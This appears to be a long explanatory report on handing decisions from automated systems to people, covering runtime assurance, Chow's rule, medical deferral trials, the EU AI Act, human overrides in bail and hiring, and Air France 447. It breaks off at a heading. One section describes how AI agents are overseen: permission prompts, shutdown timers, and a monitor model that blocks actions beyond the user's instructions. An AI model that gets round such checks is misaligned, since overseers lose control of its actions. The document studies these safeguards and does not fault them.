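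Returning control needs a separate limit. If the monitor handed control back to the neural network as soon as the obstacle was 2.21 metres away, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Designers avoid this by requiring a larger distance before control returns, for example 3 metres.

The monitor checks whether the backup could still prevent harm if the neural network's next action were the worst possible. It therefore doesn't need to detect unfamiliar inputs, which no detector can do in every case. This works only if engineers can define the harm in measurable terms and there is a safe action to fall back on. A robot can safely stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A robot's distance from a wall can show how close it is to a collision, but a program that summarises medical notes has no comparable measure of how close it is to causing harm.

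The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, applies the same principle to a human pilot. A computer continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control. Pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers made it wait until almost the last moment. False alarms are again the problem, but here a late trigger is safe because the climb is so predictable.

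Predictability depends on the computer as well as the physics. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested runtime assurance on a simulated drone for 104 hours. A backup controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the operating system did not run the backup program soon enough. Proofs about a backup controller assume that it starts on time, so the designers have to ensure that separately.

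### Chow's rule: refer when an error costs more

A doctor's referral is rarely so urgent, so medical software can weigh costs instead of watching for a physical limit. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the basic rule in 1957 and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machine should refuse to classify a case if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of referring it:

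(1 − p) × E > R

An automated system should refer a case to a person when the probability that its best answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the loss from a referral. If an error causes a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the system should refer any case in which its best answer is less than 95% likely to be right.

In medicine, a missed disease and a false diagnosis are seldom equally serious. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 1,000, a false diagnosis as 50, and a referral as 10. If the probability of disease is q, the expected loss is 1,000q for calling the patient healthy and 50(1 − q) for calling the patient ill. To minimize expected loss, the machine should call the patient healthy if q is below 1%, ill if it is above 80%, and refer everyone in between. A patient with a 5% chance of disease would go to a doctor, even though "healthy"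 is 95% likely to be right.

R has to include the doctor's time, the delay and the doctor's own mistakes, and it rises when the clinic is busy. A threshold that works on a Tuesday afternoon may send far too many cases to a doctor working alone at night.

Chow proved that the rule is optimal if the classifier's probabilities are correct, and this condition is the most likely to fail outside the tested range. A classifier can assign a probability of 99% to its answer for an image unlike any it was tested on, and Chow's rule would then leave the decision to the machine. The rule refers a case to a person only when the classifier's probability is low, so the system needs a separate check for difficult cases that receive a high probability.

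### Learning when the person does better

Chow's rule compares the machine's expected error with one fixed price for a referral. But doctors are better at some cases than at others. Learned deferral estimates this from past cases in which both the machine's answer and the person's are known. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analysed how to train such a system. If asking the person costs nothing, the best rule is to defer when

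P(person right | case) > P(machine right | case)

If a machine has a 70% chance of being right about a blurred scan and radiologists get only 60% of such scans right, the machine should keep the case. If it has a 90% chance of being right about a clear scan and radiologists get 97% of such scans right, it should defer. Chow's rule cannot produce both decisions with a single confidence threshold, because any threshold that refers the second scan also refers the first.

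Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built CoDoC, a system that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC doesn't analyze the scan itself. It learns from past cases which ranges of the AI's score are best left to the AI and which cases should go to clinicians. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.

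The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from a UK screening programme, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. With CoDoC, false positives fell by 25% while the share of missed cancers stayed the same, and the clinicians' workload fell by 66%. The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems for tuberculosis. With three of them, false positives fell by 5–15% at the same rate of missed cases.

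These results come from replaying old cases, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC's choice. They also hold only if future clinicians perform like those in the old cases. If a hospital hires less experienced readers, or if the readers see only the cases that the AI finds hard, their accuracy may change, and the learned boundaries would then be wrong. A deferral system's tested range therefore includes the clinicians who read the cases.

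In the more recent MASAI trial, Sweden's working screening programme randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In *The Lancet*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups' rates of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. These cancers appear between screening rounds and may have been missed at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the trial's test for AI-supported reading being no worse than double reading. In an earlier report from the trial, AI support had cut reading work by 44%.

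The trial is strong evidence that this form of triage is safe in a programme like Sweden's, but weaker evidence about deferral in general. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never decided alone. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of these marks from that of sending some scans to a second reader.

A German study, PRAIM, came closer to the three-way split that follows from Chow's rule. The software labelled the clearest scans as normal, warned radiologists if they were about to dismiss a highly suspicious one, and gave no opinion on the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to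 use it, so part of the difference may reflect which scans they read with it, although the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

All three systems refer a scan to a person based on either a disease score or an estimate of whether the AI or the person will be right. None refers a scan because it is unlike those the developers tested the AI on.

### What US device makers have to declare

US rules require developers to state the intended conditions of use, but leave most of the checking to clinicians. When a company seeks clearance for a device because it resembles one already on the market, its public summary must describe the diseases or conditions the device is for and, where appropriate, the intended patients. The labelling of prescription devices must cover hazards, contraindications and precautions. For software that alerts doctors to urgent scans, the Food and Drug Administration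 (FDA) also requires a description of when the software may fail or perform worse than expected, such as with poor images or certain groups of patients.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, has such limits. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of this damage. The software gives no diagnosis if it finds that the photographs aren't good enough. In the trial that supported the authorisation (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it returned a result for 819 of 852 participants, or 96%.

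The other 4% illustrate a trigger that the software can enforce. The software may not enforce the age limit, however. If a clinic photographed a 17-year-old's eyes, the software would refuse only if the clinic had entered the patient's age and the developer had programmed a check. Under the US labelling rules, the developer declares the tested range but generally doesn't have to program a check that enforces it.

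### A right to override, but no duty to ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

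Article 14 sets no numerical threshold for how uncertain an output, or how unusual an input, must be before a person has to step in. It also doesn't require the system to detect such cases and hand them over. The only specific number it gives is for the remote identification of people by their faces or other biological features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Outside those uses, the check applies to every match, whether ordinary or unusual.

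Other articles come closer to setting a trigger. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the organisation has to judge this for itself. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a possible way to make a system robust but does not require them.

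The Act's lack of numbers is understandable, because it covers uses as different as exam marking and border control. It ties oversight to the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, so a developer can set a threshold where one makes sense. But two developers of similar systems can choose very different thresholds, or none, and both can claim to comply. The Act also has no numerical rule that requires a person ever to use the override button.

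These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the revised start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

### When an AI agent stops and asks

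An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a browser or a programmer's terminal. In documents from 2025 and 2026, developers mostly say that an agent should pause for a person when an action is consequential, hard to undo or beyond what the user has authorised. They seldom treat unfamiliar input alone as a reason to pause.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early browser agent trained to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, such as trading shares. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch the agent, which paused if they left. OpenAI tested the agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases in which it should have.

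In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on the "scope of autonomy" to its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave. Under this section, the user and the agent agree on what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to check in. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer or an equivalent condition. When the timer runs out or the condition is met, the agent must stop unless an authorised user confirms the scope again. This kind of condition is simple to check and doesn't depend on the agent noticing that anything is wrong.

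Anthropic takes a less formal approach in its constitution for its Claude models (2026). Because stopping during long tasks often causes delays, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or to make its choices reversible. It says the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive action.

Some coding agents have firmer rules in the software around the model. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before it edits files or runs most commands, unless the user has approved them in advance. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which suggests that many did not read them carefully. Anthropic therefore added a mode in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's instructions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in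 a session, the agent must stop and ask the user. If no user is available, the session ends. Few AI agents have a numerical trigger like this one, which is based on attempts to exceed permission rather than on unusual inputs.

Agents also stop because they are unsure what the user wants. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined why Claude Code paused. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of pauses, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, requested missing credentials or access in 12%, and sought approval before an action in 11%. Claude sorted these reasons, so the shares are approximate. Even so, requests for formal permission seem to be a small part of what agents ask about in practice.

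Developers have good reason to use authorisation, rather than novelty, as the trigger for handing a decision to a person. Software can check whether a command is on an approved list, but nobody has defined the limits of a language model's tested range. Novelty would also be a poor guide to harm. Deleting a folder is routine but may destroy a year's work, and a program in an obscure language may be harmless even if it is unlike anything in the tests.

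A permission accounts only for situations the user foresaw when giving it. Suppose a company authorises an agent to pay invoices below €5,000, and a supplier starts sending invoices in a currency worth a hundredth as much. An invoice for 400,000 units is worth €4,000 and should go through, but the agent might stop. If the agent instead misreads an unfamiliar layout and takes the invoice number for the amount, it could pay €4,812 for a €48 order without exceeding its authority. A permission rule can't detect this second mistake, so the company would also need a check on the input or a person who reviews a sample of payments.

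### How the handovers compare

| System | Trigger | Who decides to hand over | Fallback | Return to automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car under Regulation 157 | Operating conditions lapse, a listed event or failure occurs, or the driver seems unavailable | The car asks; the driver can also take over at any time | The driver, then a safe stop after at least ten seconds | Deliberate activation; after a safe stop, only with a new engine start |
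| Runtime assurance | The machine is about to cross a physical limit | A monitor | A simple, verified controller | Automatic, once there is a larger safety margin |
| Chow's rule | Expected cost of error exceeds cost of referral | The software, using costs set in advance | A clinician | The next case |
| Learned deferral | A person is likelier to be right | The software, using past results | A clinician | The next case |
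| High-risk AI under Article 14 | None specified | The person overseeing the system | Ignore or reverse the output, or halt the system | Not specified |
| AI agents | A consequential or unauthorised action, unclear instructions, or an expired scope | The agent or the software around it | Wait for the user, or end the session | The user's approval |

The choice of fallback depends largely on whether the system can wait. A mammogram can stay in a queue until a radiologist is free, and an agent can usually leave an email unsent. These systems can use a cautious trigger, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. The F-16 can't wait at all, and a car on a motorway can't simply stop where it is until someone answers, so the car needs a driver who is ready and an automatic manoeuvre in case the driver isn't.

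Agents may lose this advantage as they take on longer tasks. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a customer database could leave it unusable until someone replies, which might be the next morning. For such a task, the designer needs to include a point at which the agent can stop without leaving things worse than before. The developer documents encourage reversible steps but don't require a tested stopping procedure of the kind Regulation 157 requires for cars.

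## Do people decide better than the rule when they override it?

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person decides it better than the rule would have. In hiring and bail decisions, people who overrode a formula mostly made things worse. Company forecasters did somewhat better, especially when they made large changes. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often made up for miscalculated risk scores.

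### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the classic argument for overriding in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data.

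The example is convincing because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Most reasons for departing from a formula are weaker. A manager may like how an applicant talks in an interview, or a judge may find a charge alarming, without knowing whether that predicts anything.

People who rely on judgment alone have rarely predicted more accurately than formulas. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians' informal predictions were more accurate in at most 5% of 136 studies. But overriding a formula is a narrower task, because the person can see the formula's answer and only has to pick out the cases where it is wrong.

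Even a few unnecessary overrides can cancel the benefit of the good ones. Suppose a formula decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them, an unusual fact that the formula doesn't consider makes its answer wrong. It is right in 90% of the other 980, or 882 cases. Someone who overrides it only in the 20 exceptional cases raises the number of right answers to 902. If the same person also mistakes 50 ordinary cases for exceptions, reversing the formula there loses 45 right answers and gains 5. The total falls to 862, which is lower than the formula's 882 without any overrides. With 20 justified overrides, it takes 25 mistaken ones to cancel the benefit.

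### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from some 400,000 applicants.

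The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour, from the same pool, went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. New workers stayed in the job 6–7% less time for each standard deviation by which the hiring manager's exception rate was higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made the most should have had the best hires. Length of stay matters to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

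Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants who got the job after every green one had turned it down. That is less likely in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held when the researchers analysed only those pools. Managers might also have made exceptions because the green applicants in a pool were unusually weak. To test whether individual exceptions were sound, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and who started work in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. They stayed roughly 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and the passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than those reds. At the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions did not seem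 to bring in faster workers either.

This is good evidence that many of the exceptions were mistakes. It is weaker evidence for banning all exceptions, because even managers who seldom overruled the test made some, and those may have been sound.

### Judges who overruled a bail prediction

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

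The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether the detention was necessary. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants below a given risk score would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilled merely for releasing few people.

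Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' own release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random whom to release. The final version, which Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, has the same main results.

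A court could not limit overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

The setting also gave judges little chance to notice a broken leg. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. People who know more about the case may do better. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

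### Small and large changes to forecasts

Many companies forecast demand with software and then let planners adjust the result, for example to account for a coming promotion that isn't in the software's data. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

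Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, offer a plausible reason why the size of a change matters. A planner who makes a big change must answer for it if it goes wrong, and so needs a good reason. Small changes often came from planners who wanted to show they were doing their job, or who were hedging because their information was unreliable. At the food manufacturer in the sample, planners adjusted 91% of forecasts.

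The researchers attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism. At the three companies where adjusting helped, it reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If planners there had made only their downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

An earlier analysis, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows how often planners at least moved the forecast in the right direction. "Smaller" here means below the median size:

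| Adjustments | Smaller: right direction | Larger: right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, three manufacturers | 55% | 74% |
| Downward, three manufacturers | 63% | 79% |
| Upward, retailer | 36% | 61% |
| Downward, retailer | 77% | 82% |

When planners at a manufacturer made small upward adjustments to demand forecasts, the direction was right only slightly more than half the time. Larger upward adjustments were more often in the right direction, but they also tended to overestimate demand by more.

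At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but planners there were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is deliberately more than they expected to sell. Anyone who scores overrides against one objective can mistake the pursuit of another for bad judgment. Angelova and colleagues tried several definitions of misconduct for this reason, and their conclusions still held.

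These results give some support to Basson and Polacheck's idea that any override of a catch formula should have to change the TAC by a minimum amount. But the planners chose the size of their changes freely, and a compulsory minimum would not improve anyone's reasons for an override. It would help only if people with weak reasons then left the formula alone, and it could do harm if they made large changes instead.

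### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. People and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

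The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One group of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
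| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so people probably have the advantage on fewer tasks today.

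### When the score itself was wrong

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for phone calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Software calculates the score, from 1 to 20, using hundreds of administrative records. A call worker sees the score and decides whether to order an investigation. If the score for a child's risk of having to leave home is 18 or more, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

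Some of the displayed scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for values that were not zero, and because other details changed as cases developed. Most were right or nearly right, but some were far off. No ethics board would have let researchers cause such errors on purpose in real abuse cases, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how people respond to a wrong score.

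*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the model would have given on correct data. It used records of 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers compensated well for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to order an investigation whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

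Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest range was the only one where they clearly investigated such cases less often. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of the families in that 57% may have needed an investigation for reasons the score doesn't cover.

The investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. In the 11–15 range, families whose scores were too low received services after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% for the other families. This check covers only the calls that workers chose to investigate, so nobody knows what investigators would have found in the others.

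The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They would have produced much the same pattern by relying on the call and giving the score little weight. But they did not ignore the score entirely. For cases that the model would have marked as mandatory with correct data, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the county introduced the score to 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had their own access to the facts: they had heard the call and could open the same administrative records that the faulty queries had misread. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, so staff who joined later might do worse. The software displayed only the final score. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

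De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of clerical errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations that found a similar one-sided pattern among judges. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. Call workers corrected mostly towards more intervention and the judges towards less, so people may be best at catching the errors that worry them more.

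### What the better overrides have in common

Private information seems to matter most. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The judges who beat the algorithm were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

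The weaker judges overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been accused of a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, although the case had nothing to do with those defendants. A written trigger could prevent some of these overrides, because no sensible condition would include an unrelated arrest.

Feedback is scarce in many of these jobs. A judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved, and a manager rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Forecasters see the sales figures but don't always learn from them. When forecasters at the three manufacturers had made an adjustment in the wrong direction, 43% of the upward adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment and reviewing the large errors.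 In their survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

Even clear feedback may not stop people from making harmful adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts while a screen showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

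Seeing a formula fail can also make people trust it too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people rely less on an algorithm after watching it repeat a mistake, and some prefer human judgment even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. This aversion is a particular problem in forecasting, where even the best possible formula will often be wrong. (People also sometimes rely on a machine too much.) Giving people some control over the output reduces the aversion, and they will knowingly accept lower accuracy in return. Small adjustments improve accuracy the least, but allowing them may be what persuades people to use the rule at all.

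Incentives change how often people override the rule, but they don't necessarily change how well people decide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

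A recommendation can change a decision-maker's incentives. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even though the risk predictions had not. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can point to it.

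### Overrides outside the tested range

The managers, judges and planners in these studies could override the rule whenever they liked, not only when a case fell outside its tested range. Most of their cases were the ordinary kind the formula was built for. The city had developed its bail algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times. A formula should perform best under those conditions, so allowing overrides only outside the tested range may do less harm than the overrides in these studies did.

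The child-welfare study comes closest to testing overrides when data fall outside the tested range, but the families were ordinary. Only the inputs were wrong, and the correct facts were available in another system. When a fish stock behaves in a way that no simulation included, there may be no correct number to look up.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add value where they are better than the machine. This gives some reason for optimism about restricted overrides, because a machine is likely to lose some of its advantage on unfamiliar cases. But people may be worse at unfamiliar cases too. A fisheries scientist, like the formula's designers, may never have seen a stock collapse.

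A direct test would randomly assign similar cases to one of three arrangements: no overrides, free overrides, or overrides only after a trigger. The closest evidence in the meta-analysis comes from three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

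### Reopening the southern bluefin catch limit

A catch formula saves governments from bargaining over every TAC, and even a correct override can weaken that benefit. Once delegations believe that a good argument can change the TAC, each has a reason to prepare one. That is why CCSBT bans "tinkering". Studies of hiring or bail can't measure this effect, because no one negotiates with the manager or the judge over whether the rule should apply.

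Since 2021, however, CCSBT's members have been free to consider other data before they set the TAC, Mongabay reports, including figures from the sashimi market and from Australian ranches, which fatten young tuna in pens at sea. At the commission's meeting in October 2025, Pew Charitable Trusts, a US non-profit that works on fisheries, asked members to adopt the management procedure's advice automatically instead, but they did not discuss the request.

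The argument for automatic adoption is that prices and ranch conditions give members commercial reasons to want a different total allowable catch (TAC), and nobody has tested how the formula performs when someone adjusts its result for those reasons. Indonesia's request at the same meeting shows how such pressure could arise. It asked to raise its allocation from 1,366 tonnes, or 6.6% of the TAC, to at least 3,000 tonnes. At its present share, it would receive about 1,565 tonnes of the 23,647 planned for 2027–2029. To give it 3,000 tonnes without taking fish from anyone else, the members would have to add about 1,400 tonnes to the formula's TAC. They left all the shares unchanged, but a commission that can change the formula's TAC will always be able to settle a dispute over shares by raising it.

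The other side has a reasonable case. Market and ranch figures can reveal catches that boats failed to report, which matters in a fishery with a long history of under-reporting. Governments may also be more willing to stay in a commission that leaves them the final decision. After failing to get a larger share, Indonesia said it would be "evaluating its participation in CCSBT".

The argument about unreported catches is weaker than it looks, because the scientific committee can already treat them as exceptional circumstances. Pew's proposal covers scientific advice, so it would presumably still allow this. Members would lose only the ability to act on market data that the scientists had not found important. The argument about participation is harder to answer, because a formula can't bind a country that is no longer a member.

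Members are free to depart from the formula's TACs, but Glen Holmes of Pew told Mongabay that they have so far kept to them in practice. The most recent run gave them the largest increase the formula allows, so they had little reason to depart from it. If a later run produces a cut, a government that objects will be able to bring up sashimi prices or ranch data before the members agree on a TAC.

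## What goes wrong when nobody overrides, or the override comes too late?

Managers and judges who overrode a working formula mostly made its results worse, but a rule that has stopped working can do far more damage if nobody overrides it. Sometimes nobody notices that conditions have left the tested range, or people notice but do nothing. In other cases, the person who takes over isn't ready, or the fallback is itself dangerous. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 involved the last three of these failures, even though the trigger worked correctly.

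### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer matched. This was the right response, since an autopilot acting on a false airspeed can steer an aircraft into danger.

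BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, reconstructs what followed:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | A copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts, and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
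| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The sensor fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic systems and hold a set thrust and nose angle, which would have kept the aircraft safe while the crew worked out what had failed.

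Instead, the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. BEA's simulation of the first minute indicates that without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually left but hardly changed altitude.

The autopilot's disconnection alerted the crew to a problem without identifying it. The central display did not show that the airspeeds disagreed, although the computers had detected this. The copilots noticed the loss of speed information, but neither called for the procedure for handling it. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but never at high altitude, where they also had no training in flying the aircraft by hand. The trigger therefore passed control to pilots who had less than a minute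 to respond and had never practised doing so in those conditions.

### A known fault

Airbus, Air France and the European regulator already knew that ice could block these probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different type, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The regulator had reviewed earlier incidents and decided not to require the change.

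Part of the reason was that crews were supposed to have a safe fallback procedure. BEA examined 13 similar losses of airspeed data and found no sign that any of the crews had applied it, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had concluded from such incidents that the procedure kept the risk under control, even though the crews had managed without it.

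Thirteen safe outcomes are also weak evidence. Even if each such event independently had a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control, 13 events would pass without one about 5% of the time. To find out whether a fallback works, an operator has to check both whether people use it and whether they survive.

### Fallbacks that add to the danger

When the speed readings failed, the A330's flight controls switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. The pilots had to rely on a stall warning, but if the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning. By then the aircraft was so deeply stalled that lowering the nose, the correct action, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

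The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show pilots where to point the nose, also misled the crew. It disappeared and reappeared several times, and when the stall warning sounded, its bars indicated that the pilots should climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The crew had not started the procedure, which included switching the flight director off.

A fallback can cause harm even when no person makes a mistake in carrying it out. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but here the safe action was to stay still. Cruise recalled the software for its whole fleet.

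### How quickly drivers can take over

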